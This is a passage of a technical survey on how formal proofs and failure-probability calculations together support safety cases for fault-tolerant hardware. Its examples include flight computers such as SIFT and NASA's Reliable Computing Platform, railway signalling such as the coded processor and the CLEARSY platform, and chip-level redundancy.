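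ISO 26262 handles systematic faults through requirements on the development process. To verify a hardware design at ASIL D, it highly recommends inspection and recommends simulation and prototyping, but its table of methods does not include formal verification. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) note in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* that the standard lists formal methods only for software architecture and software units.

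A chip can have two ratings because systematic and random faults have separate requirements. Texas Instruments sells a microcontroller whose development process is certified to ASIL D but whose protection against random faults is rated only ASIL B. Even ASIL D development is not equivalent to development under DO-254, the aviation hardware standard. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) cites an earlier comparison by the same authors, which concluded that ISO 26262 does not reach the same level of design integrity.

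### Industrial plants

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of failure rates and, for equipment that rarely has to act, a range for the probability of failure on demand.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
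| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Suppose the controller that shuts down a chemical reactor develops hidden dangerous faults at 500 FIT, and staff test it once a year. A fault goes undetected for half a year on average, so the probability of failure on demand is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 2 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, in the SIL 3 band, with no change to the hardware.

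Besides limiting the probability of failure, IEC 61508 sets a minimum for the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either harmless or detected. According to Texas Instruments' *SIL and ASIL Classification* (2023), a complex device with no redundant partner needs 99% for SIL 3 and cannot reach SIL 4. With one redundant partner, 90% is enough for SIL 3. Engineers who rely on redundancy also have to assign part of the failure rate, the beta factor, to causes that disable both channels at once.

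For software, IEC 61508 has tables that recommend techniques, including formal proof, more or less strongly at each level. "SIL 3" therefore means that hardware has a calculated failure probability within a band, but that software was developed using the techniques for that level. Rushby's objection to aviation's software levels also applies to these tables.

### A proof about automated driving

Krook and colleagues propose a way to combine a proof and a probability in one argument for self-driving cars. They begin with a "risk norm", the shortest acceptable average time between collisions of a given severity. For pedestrians, it ranges from 100,000 hours for impacts below 10 km/h to a billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h. They assume that a car on a 50 km/h urban road encounters a pedestrian in the roadway once every 1,000 hours. The car may therefore have a collision below 10 km/h in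 at most 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%, of these encounters.

The formal part ignores the 1% and aims to prove that no collision ever happens. It rests on four simple models:

- **Road:** the car never reverses, and pedestrians never exceed a certain speed.
- **Sensing:** the error in a detected pedestrian's estimated position stays within a fixed limit, and the car never mistakes a pedestrian ahead for one behind.
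- **Planning:** the car brakes as hard as it can whenever a safety condition is false.
- **Acting:** the car's real acceleration exceeds the requested one by no more than a small margin.

This example is illustrative and assumes that a proof exists instead of constructing one. It divides the 1% arbitrarily among sensing, planning and acting. If all three behave as modelled in at least 99% of encounters, a collision occurs in at most 1%. The calculation adds the three failure probabilities, as the general bound does, so it does not require the three to fail independently. It is also cautious in one respect, because a sensing error will not always lead to a collision.

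This approach lets engineers test sensing against its model on recorded drives before the rest of the car exists, and the recordings remain useful when other components change.

But the 0.99 covers only the mildest collisions. The proof does not establish how hard the car hits someone when an assumption fails. For impacts above 40 km/h, the same arithmetic allows one failure in a million encounters (1,000 / 10⁹), so the assumptions must hold with probability 0.999999 unless engineers can show that failures lead only to slow impacts. Showing a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 encounters without a failure, or 300,000 hours of ordinary driving at the assumed encounter rate. Showing a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million encounters without a failure, or 3 billion hours.

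The budget also has no entry for the road model, which Krook and colleagues leave as an assumption without evidence. If a pedestrian moved faster than the model allows in 1% of encounters, the bound on collisions would double to 2%. The budget leaves out doubt about the proof itself too, because they treat the correctness of the formalism and the tools as a separate matter.

The models also leave out hardware, so its faults must fit within the shares for sensing, planning and acting. A fault that occurs at 10 FIT and lasts for a one-hour trip has only about a 10⁻⁸ probability of being present at a given encounter. If the same fault stayed hidden for the car's 9,500-hour life, the average probability would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 50 times what the norm allows for the most severe collisions.

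## Proving that a majority of processors suffices, then computing the odds of a majority

Krook and colleagues only assume that a proof about their car exists, whereas researchers working on flight computers had been combining real proofs with calculated failure probabilities since the 1980s.

### SIFT

SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) was an experimental flight-control computer that SRI International, a California research institute, designed for NASA. It contained up to eight identical computers, each with a mean time between failures of less than 2,000 hours. The whole system was supposed to have a probability of life-threatening failure of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. That is equivalent to a mean time between failures of about a million years, and is ten times stricter than aviation's usual limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

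*Design Verification of SIFT* (Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz, 1987) describes how SRI argued for SIFT's reliability from the failure rate of a single computer, which engineers can measure, because nobody can test a computer for a million years. SIFT ran each critical task on three or five of its computers, and software voted on the results. If a computer kept disagreeing with the rest, another program removed it from service and gave its tasks to the others. SIFT could therefore fail in two ways. It could run out of good computers, or several could break before the program had time to remove the first.

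SRI calculated the probability of these failures with a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. Each state in the SIFT model was defined by how many computers had permanent faults, how many had transient faults and how many the software had removed.

The statement "system safe" connects the Markov model to the proof, and is the hardware assumption A in "A implies S". It is true when every task has enough good copies to outvote the bad ones. The model gives the probability that it stays true for the whole flight, and the proof shows that SIFT computes the right outputs while it is true.

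The proof used a stack of specifications. The top one has eight axioms and does not mention processors, so a flight-control engineer can read it and judge whether it describes the right behaviour. Lower ones introduce replicas and voting, then separate clocks and messages, then the Pascal programs. SRI used machine-checked proofs to show that each lower specification implies the one above it, and found four design errors that would have been hard to find by testing.

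Several parts of the argument stayed outside the machine-checked proof:

- SRI assumed that the processor and the Pascal compiler were correct.
- The algorithm that lets the computers agree on a sensor reading had only a hand proof.
- SRI wrote down what the Markov model takes for granted, for example that a computer never returns once the software has removed it, and proved these statements from the design. But only human readers checked that the list was adequate and that the model's rates were right.
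- Without a real set of task schedules, SRI did not prove that every state the model counted as safe had enough copies of every critical task.

The proofs show that voting gives the right result however a faulty computer behaves, but the proofs about removing that computer assume that it broadcasts at least one wrong result in every cycle. A real fault could produce no wrong results until a second fault occurred, and SRI left that case out. Owre, Rushby and colleagues later called SIFT's formal treatment "far from complete" in *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (1995).

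### Byzantine faults

One of the four design errors concerned clocks. SIFT's computers had to keep their clocks in step, and early work on the specification showed that three clocks are not enough if one is faulty.

The concept of a Byzantine fault came out of the SIFT project. A component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way at all, and the hardest case is a component that sends different values to different receivers. Suppose computer A reads an altitude sensor and sends 1,000 feet to B and 2,000 feet to C. When B and C compare what they received, C reports 2,000, and B cannot tell whether A sent two different values or C is misreporting.

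A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each pass on the value they received from A. If A is faulty, all three still end up with the same three reports, so any fixed rule for choosing among them gives the same answer. If C is faulty instead, B and D each hold at least two correct reports out of three, so the majority is right.

In general, a system needs 3m + 1 computers to survive m Byzantine faults, which is four for one fault and seven for two. Simple voting on results needs only 2m + 1. Owre and colleagues contrast Byzantine faults with two easier kinds: symmetric faults, which give every receiver the same wrong value, and manifest faults, which every good receiver can detect. Five computers ought to survive two symmetric faults, or even four manifest ones. But a standard Byzantine algorithm treats every fault as the worst kind, so with five computers it survives only one.

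### One ideal processor, in layers

In 1989 NASA's Langley Research Center began applying formal methods to the Reliable Computing Platform, which borrowed many of SIFT's ideas but dropped the removal of faulty computers. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) justify this choice in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform* by noting that two respected earlier designs, FTMP and FTP, had each removed a good processor instead of the faulty one after experimenters injected a single fault. The Langley design keeps every processor until landing and outvotes the bad ones, so its reliability model needs no measurements of how quickly the system detects and removes faults.

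The processors also run in step. *Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model* (Rushby, 1991) describes a test flight of the AFTI-F16, an experimental fighter whose three flight computers ran independently and read the sensors at slightly different times. On that flight, its 44th, differences between the readings sent the computers down different branches of the control program, and each marked the others as failed. The aircraft flew home on a single digital computer, although no hardware had broken.

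By 1994 the Langley specification had six layers:

1. One ideal processor that never fails takes the sensor inputs and its current state and computes its next state. This defines correct behaviour for everything below.
2. Several replicas do the same computation in perfect step, then overwrite parts of their memory with the majority's version.
3. Each step, or frame, splits into four phases: compute, broadcast the results, vote, and synchronise the clocks.
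4. Each processor has its own clock. The clocks of good processors differ by no more than a fixed amount, so a processor that waits for that amount plus the longest message delay can safely read its mailbox.
5. Processors vote only on the data that recovery requires, which saves computing time.
6. A detailed description covers how each processor lays out its memory, starts its tasks and fills its mailboxes.

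The team proved that each layer implements the one above. The proofs stop at a detailed design, because nobody had yet built the machine or chosen the algorithm for distributing sensor readings.

The step from the second layer to the first contains the central theorem. The specification gives each processor a counter, which stands at zero while the processor is faulty and afterwards counts the frames since the fault. The counter exists only for the proof, and the real processors cannot read it. A processor counts as "working" once it has been free of faults for a fixed recovery period. Let W be the condition that a majority of the processors are working in every frame. Then

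W implies s = V(v₁, …, vᵣ)

where s is the output of the ideal processor, v₁ to vᵣ are the results of the r replicas, and V picks out the majority's values. Nothing in the theorem restricts what a faulty processor does.

In *Provable Transient Recovery for Frame-Based, Fault-Tolerant Computing Systems*, Di Vito and Butler (1992) summarise the proof in two parts. First, the replicas' majority state at the start is the ideal processor's starting state. Second, whenever the replicas take a step that W allows, their majority state changes exactly as the ideal processor's would. By induction, the two states match for the whole flight.

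### Recovering from a transient fault

A transient fault can leave a processor's memory full of wrong values. A wrong value disappears when a vote replaces it, or when the task that produces it runs again on good inputs. But if tasks use one another's outputs in a loop, a wrong value could circulate forever.

Butler and colleagues give an example with seven tasks spread over four frames. Task 1 uses the result of task 7, task 2 uses the result of task 1, and so on through tasks 3, 4 and 6 back to task 7. Their rule requires the processors to vote on at least one value in every such loop. Voting on just one of these six results would satisfy it.

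It follows that a chain of unvoted values can never return to its starting point, so it can be no longer than the number of stored results. From this they prove an upper limit on recovery time:

frames to recover ≤ L × (N + 1) + 1

where L is the number of frames in the schedule and N the number of stored results. For the seven tasks, the limit is 4 × 8 + 1 = 33 frames. With frames of 50 milliseconds, that is less than two seconds.

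The proof depends on certain hardware features. A fault can corrupt the program counter, which records the next instruction to run, so a clock interrupt must trigger the vote and the voting code must be in read-only memory. Di Vito and Butler add memory protection and timers so that a task running on wrong data cannot overwrite results that have already been recovered or use another task's time.

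### The odds of a majority

The theorem leaves one number to calculate, the probability that W fails. Take the earlier example of a flight computer whose hardware fails permanently at 10⁻⁴ per hour, and install several of them. Over ten hours, λt = 10⁻³ for each processor. Assume that they fail independently and that nobody repairs them in flight. If k failures are enough to end the majority among n processors, then

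P(no majority) ≈ C(n, k) × (10⁻³)ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k processors from n.

| Processors | Failures that end the majority | C(n, k) | Probability in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Four processors do worse than three, because two failures leave no majority in either case and are more likely among four processors. The fourth is added to handle Byzantine faults. Five processors just reach aviation's usual target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ over ten hours, but miss NASA's stricter target by a factor of ten. Seven processors meet both targets.

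The figure for seven processors needs a qualification, because the clock algorithm works only if at most (n − 1)/3 of the clocks are faulty, as Butler and colleagues note in their 1992 report. With seven processors, that means two. If every processor failure also made its clock faulty, three failures would break the system, and the probability would be 35 × 10⁻⁹, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. That is a thousand times higher than the original figure and misses both targets.

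Langley intended to synchronise the clocks with dedicated hardware, which could be much simpler than a whole processor. If clock circuits cause a tenth of each processor's failures, the probability of losing three clocks is 35 × (10⁻⁴)³, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The probability of losing either the majority or three clocks is then at most 7 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Adding transient faults

The calculation so far leaves out transient faults, which Butler and colleagues assume are ten times as frequent as permanent ones. Their Markov model of four processors includes both. In the table, λp and λT are one processor's rates of permanent and transient faults, R is the fraction of transient faults from which a processor recovers, and ρ is the rate at which it does so.

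| From | To | Cause | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four good | One recovering | A transient fault that voting can clear | 4RλT |
| All four good | One lost | A permanent fault, or a transient one that voting cannot clear | 4λp + 4(1 − R)λT |
| One recovering | All four good | Voting has restored the memory | ρ |
| One recovering | One lost | A permanent fault in the recovering processor | λp |
| One recovering | Failed | Any fault in one of the other three | 3λp + 3λT |
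| One lost | Failed | Any fault in one of the other three | 3λp + 3λT |

The model counts two bad processors out of four as a failure and allows no way back, even though a real system might survive.

The proof justifies leaving out of this model any row that leads directly from "all four good" to "failed". Residual faults in the power-steering chip took that route, but here the theorem rules it out, because three good processors outvote a bad one whatever it does.

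The second feature is the value of R. Without a proof, engineers would have to estimate R by injecting faults into a real machine and counting how often it recovered. Langley's proof shows that voting always removes the errors from a single transient fault within a limited time, so R = 1. It also gives a limit on the recovery time, from which engineers can calculate ρ.

When recovery is much faster than the arrival of new faults, the model has a simple approximate solution:

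P(failure) ≈ C(n, k) × [(λp + (1 − R)λT)t]ᵏ⁻¹ × (λp + λT)t

All but the last of the k faults must put a processor out of action for good, while the last can be of either kind. With the rates from the 1991 paper, λp = 10⁻⁴ and λT = 10⁻³ per hour, a ten-hour flight gives these probabilities:

| Processors | R = 0 | R = 0.9 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
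| 7 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Perfect recovery lowers the failure probability by a factor of 11 with four processors, 121 with five and about 1,300 with seven. Butler and colleagues plot the same relationship and remark that the effect increases with the number of processors.

Even with R = 1, every figure is 11 times higher than in the calculation without transient faults, because a transient fault can occur when the system can't tolerate another fault. Five processors now miss both targets, and seven still meet NASA's 10⁻⁹ only if R is above about 96%.

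The recovery time matters much less. In the four-processor model, recovery takes 33 frames of 50 milliseconds, and the chance that a second fault arrives in that time is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸, compared with a total of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵.

Recovery from about 80 injected faults in a row would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that R exceeds the 96% threshold. That is not many tests, so avoiding them is a weak reason to use a proof. A stronger reason is that the 80 faults would have to be a fair sample of what lightning, radio interference and cosmic rays do to a processor, and nobody has a list from which to draw such a sample. The proof covers any corruption of a processor's changeable memory, so engineers need to know only how often transient faults occur.

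### What the method takes on trust

The failure rates come from field data or from empirical models, and an error in them has a larger effect on the result as redundancy increases. With seven processors, doubling the permanent failure rate multiplies the probability of losing the majority by 16. If each processor failed once in 2,000 hours, as SIFT's computers did at best, λt would be 5 × 10⁻³, and the probability of losing the majority of seven processors to permanent faults alone would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁸.

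Multiplying the processors' probabilities also requires independence. Butler and colleagues consider this reasonable if the processors are electrically isolated, in separate cases with separate power supplies, and they regard measuring the actual dependence as infeasible. A processor fails with probability 10⁻³, so if even one such failure in a million also disabled most of the others, this shared cause alone would reach NASA's 10⁻⁹.

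A strong radio field can reach every computer at once, even if the computers have separate power supplies. The 1992 report by Butler and colleagues quotes an FAA handbook on a military Tornado that crashed in Germany, killing its crew, after such a field apparently upset its digital flight controls. The Langley design recovers from a transient fault only if a majority of the processors are unaffected, and the report leaves larger upsets to future work.

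The team assumed that verification makes design errors negligible, rather than estimating their probability. Their own experience gives reason to doubt that assumption. To check that the axioms of the lowest layer could all be true at once, they filled in values for a toy computer with two words of memory and two tasks. Three axioms were impossible to satisfy. One of them required any two stored results to occupy different places in the mailbox, even if the processors sent them in different frames. A theorem prover can derive anything from contradictory axioms, so a proof that used one of these would have established nothing. The team corrected all three. The toy computer shows that many of the axioms are now consistent, but not that they describe a real machine correctly.

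When SRI's researchers checked the published proof of a clock-synchronisation algorithm by machine, they found mistakes in the main theorem's proof and in all but one of its supporting lemmas. After they corrected these, a researcher at another company found that one of the new axioms could not hold for clocks that keep perfect time. Owre and colleagues treat this as a question of whether a specification matches its writers' intent, which people have to settle through review and test cases.

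Engineers also cannot check the final probability against experience, because they cannot observe enough failures this rare. Butler and colleagues conclude that engineers must use formal reasoning to establish that their reliability models are conservative. Such reasoning can show that a model follows from its assumptions, but whether a radio field can disrupt several separated processors at once is an empirical question.

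The 1994 report verified the Markov model's two key assumptions but did not formally connect the model to the specification. An analyst still had to translate one into the other by hand, and could easily carry over the second layer's majority condition while overlooking the fourth layer's stricter clock condition.

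## Proofs that state which hardware faults they survive

Langley's theorem for replicated flight computers holds no matter what a faulty processor does, but it requires several extra processors. A proof about a single chip or program often can't rely on a majority of working copies, so it needs a precise list of the faults it allows, called the fault model.

### Writing a fault into the model

A formal model of a digital machine is a rule that gives the next state, a long string of bits, from the current state and the inputs:

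s(t + 1) = F(s(t), i(t))

To allow for transient faults, the proof's writer adds an error pattern e(t), a string of the same length with a 1 wherever a bit flips:

s(t + 1) = F(s(t), i(t)) ⊕ e(t)

The symbol ⊕ means "flip the marked bits". If every e(t) is zero, the machine has no faults. If e(t) could be anything at every step, the machine could jump to any state at any time, and no useful theorem would hold. The writer therefore limits the faults, for example to at most k bit flips in any N clock cycles. Many proofs use k = 1, and the theorem must then hold for every input and every position and time of the flip. The method works for circuits, programs and, more recently, neural networks.

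In the schema "A implies S", this limit becomes part of A. If flips arrive independently at a rate λ, two flips occur within w hours of each other at a rate of about λ²w. For the 130 FIT chip in the neutron-beam example and a one-second window, that rate is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per hour.

S can take two forms. A masking theorem shows that the outputs are right despite the fault. A detection theorem shows that either the outputs are right or the machine detects the fault and stops. Detection usually needs less redundancy, and it is enough for a system that has a safe state, such as a train that can stop on the track. It is not enough for an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop.

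### A check code in every value

In the 1980s, RER line A, a suburban railway through Paris, was full. Trains could run closer together only if computers supervised their spacing and speed. Chartier (2007) explains in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* that the operator, RATP, had to find ways to detect hardware errors and to keep mistakes out of the software.

For the hardware, the consortium behind the new system developed the vital coded processor, which carries a check code with every safety-related value. In a simplified version with small numbers, the constant is 97 and each variable has its own signature, a fixed number smaller than 97. The machine stores a value x as 97x plus the signature. If x = 5 has the signature 10, the machine stores 495. If y = 9 has the signature 23, it stores 896. Their sum is 1,391, which is 97 × 14 + 33. The quotient, 14, is the correct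 sum of x and y, and the remainder, 33, is the sum of the two signatures. A tool can compute that remainder before the program runs.

| Hardware error | What happens to the remainder |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic goes wrong | It differs from 33, except by chance |
| The processor subtracts instead of adding | It is 84 |
| The processor fetches a different variable, with signature 41, instead of y | It is 51 |
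| Memory keeps a value from the previous cycle | It contains the wrong date, a term that changes every cycle |
| The program takes a wrong branch | A separate running code for the path does not match |

A hardware checker compares the signature that the running program produces with a reference value in read-only memory. If they differ, it forces the system into a safe state.

If an error replaced a stored word with a random one, the wrong word would pass the check about one time in 97. With a 40-bit check code, the probability would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². Chartier gives a theoretical rate of 10⁻¹² per hour for the coded processor alone, and 10⁻⁹ per hour when the calculation includes transmission between train and track.

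But faults do not produce random words. One flipped bit changes the stored word by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97, so the check catches any single-bit flip. If bits 0 and 24 both flip from 0 to 1, though, the word grows by 2²⁴ + 1 = 16,777,217, which is 97 × 172,961, so the remainder stays the same and the wrong value passes. A longer code makes such patterns rarer, but the theoretical rate still depends on an assumption about which errors real hardware makes.

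The code detects errors within one computer, so safety does not require a second. *A High Availability Vital Computer for Railway Applications* describes a design that pairs two coded computers only to keep trains running when one computer stops.

### Proved software on line 14

The code cannot detect a mistake in the program itself, because the processor would execute the faulty program correctly. The developers of Météor, the driverless Métro line 14 that opened in 1998, therefore used the B method. A programmer first writes an abstract model with variables, operations and an invariant, which is a property that must always hold. One of Chartier's examples is that a train can have a target only if it has the right equipment, a known location and automatic mode switched on. The programmer then refines the model in steps until it is concrete enough to translate into program code. Each step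 generates proof obligations, small theorems that, once proved, together show that the new version still does what the previous one specified.

The Météor model had 1,150 components and 115,000 lines of B. It generated 27,800 proof obligations, and the developers proved all of them. The resulting safety-critical code was 86,000 lines of Ada. People still had to translate the written requirements into B. The B method also does not cover interrupts, real-time behaviour or operating-system kernels.

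Le Rail (2021), a French railway magazine, describes the two techniques as complementary. B protects the source code against design and coding errors, and the coded processor guarantees that the application runs as written in the source code. The coded processor also detects compiler errors, because the reference signature is calculated from the source code and a compiler error produces a mismatch just as a broken chip does. Dollé, in *Vital Software*, reports that Siemens combined the techniques in the same way. In the bound P(A fails) + P(V fails), the check code reduces the hardware term and also removes the compiler as a source of doubt about the proof.

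### Two ordinary chips

CLEARSY, a French engineering company, uses comparison instead of a check code. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes a small board with two commercial microcontrollers. Under the railway standards, each microcontroller is taken to have a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A developer writes a B model and proves it. CLEARSY's own compiler turns the model into one binary, and GCC compiles a C translation of the model into another. Each microcontroller runs both binaries and compares their variables every cycle. The two microcontrollers also compare variables with each other at least every 50 milliseconds. Any mismatch switches the outputs off, and the board stays off until someone resets it. An output also needs both microcontrollers to be running, because one supplies the power and the other the command.

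The comparison makes independent failures almost irrelevant. Both chips would have to fail within the same 50 milliseconds, which happens about 2 × (10⁻⁵)² × (1.4 × 10⁻⁵), or 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, times per hour. Even then, the board would detect the fault unless both chips failed in the same way.

The remaining hazard is a common-cause failure that gives the same wrong result everywhere. If one chip failure in 1,000 were of this kind, the dangerous failure rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4. Nobody has proved any of the software tools correct, so the argument also depends on the two compilers not making the same mistake. The safety case neglects identical failures once an analysis has ruled out shared causes. Lecomte and colleagues compare the probability of such failures to that of the atmosphere disappearing, but no measurement supports this. The two microcontrollers are the same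 type, so they share any design bugs. The main protection is that the two binaries probably use different instruction sequences.

The platform cost several million euros to develop. The board costs about a tenth as much as existing alternatives, and proof replaces unit and integration testing. *Low Cost High Integrity Platform* (Lecomte, 2020) lists earlier certified uses of the platform's building blocks in platform-door controllers in São Paulo and Stockholm. CLEARSY (2021) announced a general SIL 4 certificate, and CLEARSY (2026) reports more than 1,000 controllers in service. If 1,000 of them ran continuously for a year without a dangerous failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a bound at least 30 times the SIL 4 limit.

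### Circuits that vote on every bit

Chip designers can protect each stored bit by keeping three copies and adding a small circuit, the voter, that outputs the majority value. In 2015 Dmitry Burlyaev and Pascal Fradet described this triplication as an automatic transformation that works on any circuit. Using the Coq proof assistant, which checks proofs mechanically, they proved that the transformed circuit masks every transient fault if at most one occurs in any K clock cycles. They also verified a more intricate scheme that repeats each computation and rolls back when the results differ, because a hidden single point of failure was harder to rule out by inspection there.

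Car-chip makers have to verify particular designs under time pressure, so they use model checkers, tools that search all the behaviours of a design for a violation. Busch's *Automated Safety Verification for Automotive Microcontrollers* describes the method used at Infineon. Engineers cut the wire that leaves each protected register and let the tool assign any value on the far side. They then require that exactly n bits differ across the cut, so one proof covers every choice of n faulty bits. For n = 1, the tool proved that an alarm always follows within a fixed number of cycles. For triplicated registers, it also proved that the value the rest of the chip reads does not change.

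The largest modules had about 1,500 protected register bits. For one large module, the longest proof took under two and a half hours. The work also exposed mistakes, including registers whose alarms were not connected to the combined alarm.

In ISO 26262 terms, a proof like this gives 100% diagnostic coverage of single flips in the protected registers. Such a proof cannot establish partial coverage. A typical error-correcting code catches up to 70% of triple flips, but a model checker can show only that it misses some. Engineers need simulation or some other method to get the 70% figure.

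Infineon's theorems about multiple flips also need an exclusion. If both copies of a duplicated bit flip, they still agree and no alarm follows, so the proof assumes that at least one pair disagrees. Infineon makes joint flips unlikely by storing one copy inverted and keeping the copies apart on the chip, but the proof does not show how unlikely they are. The proof applies to the design's source code, so Busch planned further proofs at the level of logic gates to make sure that the software that converts source code into gates had not removed the redundant copies.

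*Fault Proof*, by Traskov, Ehrenberg and colleagues, shows how much a proof's result depends on where faults are assumed to occur. Engineers from the car supplier Continental and the software company Mentor Graphics analysed a small communication circuit whose clock generator had triplicated protection. When faults could occur only in the clock generator, a tool proved that the voters masked all of them. When faults could occur anywhere, including in the voters, the share masked fell to between 87.6% and 95.1%, depending on which types of circuit element could fail. A fault in the final stage after the vote, for example, goes straight to the output.

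The unmasked faults can do harm for some input, so 87.6% is a cautious estimate. The exhaustive analysis of 2,648 faults in the clock generator took 4 hours 25 minutes. Simulating the same number took under 12 minutes but detected only 54.6% of them, because four test cases exercise only a small part of the circuit's behavior.

### Programs on unreliable hardware

Programs can also contain redundancy. In 2007 Frances Perry and colleagues published a fault-tolerant typed assembly language, in which a program computes everything twice and special instructions compare the copies before writing to memory. A type system, a set of rules that a tool can check automatically, ensures that the copies stay separate. The fault model allows one transient fault per run and assumes that error-correcting codes protect main memory. Perry and colleagues proved that a program that obeys the rules either produces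 its normal output or detects the fault before writing wrong data. Protected programs took 34% longer to run.

The type checker examines the compiled code, which matters because an optimising compiler may delete the second of two identical computations as redundant. The program would still be correct on perfect hardware but would lose its protection against faults.

Other methods allow some wrong results and bound how often they occur. In Rely, a programming language that Michael Carbin, Sasa Misailovic and Martin Rinard presented in 2013, a programmer states the required probability that each result is correct. A second specification gives the probability that each hardware operation works. Rely multiplies the probabilities of the operations that a result depends on. If a result needs 1,000 multiplications and each one fails with probability 10⁻⁷, the result is correct with probability at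 least (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.9999. This rule works only if the number of operations has an upper limit.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) analyze a loop without such a limit. A counter x starts at 1, and the program stops when x reaches 100. In each iteration the hardware fails with probability p = 10⁻⁷. Otherwise x rises by 1 with probability 0.75 and falls by 1 with probability 0.25. They seek a lower bound on the probability that the program finishes without a hardware failure.

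Let f(x) be a proposed lower bound when the counter is at x. It is valid if it meets two conditions:

0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 for x ≤ 100

f(x) ≤ (1 − p) × [0.75 f(x + 1) + 0.25 f(x − 1)] for x ≤ 99

The second condition means that the bound at x is no greater than its average value one iteration later, counting a hardware failure as zero. Wang and colleagues try the form f(x) = e^(ax + b) and choose a and b to make f(1) as large as possible. Dividing the second condition by f(x) gives

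1 ≤ (1 − p) × [0.75e^a + 0.25e^(−a)]

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average step is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. So the bracket is at least e^(a/2), and the condition holds if a/2 ≥ −ln(1 − p), which gives a ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷. The first condition is tightest at x = 100, where it requires 100a + b ≤ 0, so b ≈ −2 × 10⁻⁵. Therefore

f(1) = e^(a + b) ≈ e^(−0.0000198) ≈ 0.99998

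A rough check gives the same result. The counter has to rise by 99 at an average of 0.5 per iteration, so the program runs for 198 iterations on average. Multiplying 198 by 10⁻⁷ gives 1.98 × 10⁻⁵.

The method also requires the program to end with probability 1. Without that requirement, f(x) = 1 would meet both conditions for a program that ran forever on perfect hardware and never produced a result.

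The value of p is an input to the theorem. If an iteration took 10 nanoseconds, p = 10⁻⁷ would mean ten hardware failures a second, while a computer that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would have a p of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The theorem holds for either value, and only measurements can show which one describes a particular machine.

### Fault trees and control logic together

In a nuclear power plant, a mistake in the control logic may cause trouble only when a particular component has already failed. Fault trees handle component failures well but have no mature method for software failures. Model checking finds mistakes in the logic but becomes too slow when it has to consider every combination of component failures. Lahtinen and Björkman (2016), in *Feasibility study on the integration of PRA methods and model checking*, a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, combine the two methods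 in three steps:

1. Use the fault tree to list its minimal cut sets, the combinations of failures that cause the accident but would no longer do so if any one failure were absent.
2. Take the shortest of these and assume that only some of their failures have happened.
3. Use the model checker to find out whether the control logic now fails anyway.

Suppose that, in a fault tree, an accident requires two sensors to fail, each with a probability of 10⁻³. If their failures are independent, the pair contributes 10⁻⁶ to the accident probability. If a logic error lets the first sensor's failure cause the accident alone, that failure contributes 10⁻³, and the analyst adds it to the tree as a separate cause.

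Lahtinen and Björkman tried the method on a simulated water tank with two level sensors, two processing units, a voting unit and a valve. The full model had 35 possible failures and 6.1 × 10¹⁶ reachable states. Limiting the model to the six failures in cut sets of length two reduced the number of states to 1.6 × 10¹⁰. The tool checked that whenever the water level becomes low, the valve eventually closes. This property sets no deadline, so a valve that closed after the tank had emptied would also pass.

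The check found no logic errors in this small example, but it showed that the two models treated a broken processing unit differently. In the model checker, a broken unit could send any output, and this alone could cause the accident. In the fault tree, it could only go silent. Arbitrary false commands were left out of the tree because they were improbable, which may have been reasonable, but the tree's total therefore did not include them.

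The method also misses logic errors that appear only with failures outside the short cut sets. In earlier work, VTT could analyse a whole plant only after heavy simplification.

### When the fault is not on the list

A theorem about single bit flips gives no guarantee when one particle flips two bits, even if it proves that each flip is harmless alone. The system may still survive, but an assessor can't use the theorem to show it. Xue (2024), in *Evaluating Hardware Reliability in the Presence of Soft Errors*, applied formal analysis to Ibex, a small open processor core, and found pairs of flips that cause a system failure although neither flip has any effect alone.

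Let c be the model's coverage, the fraction of real fault events that it allows, and let λ now be the rate of all fault events. Then

rate at which A fails ≤ (1 − c)λ + λ²w

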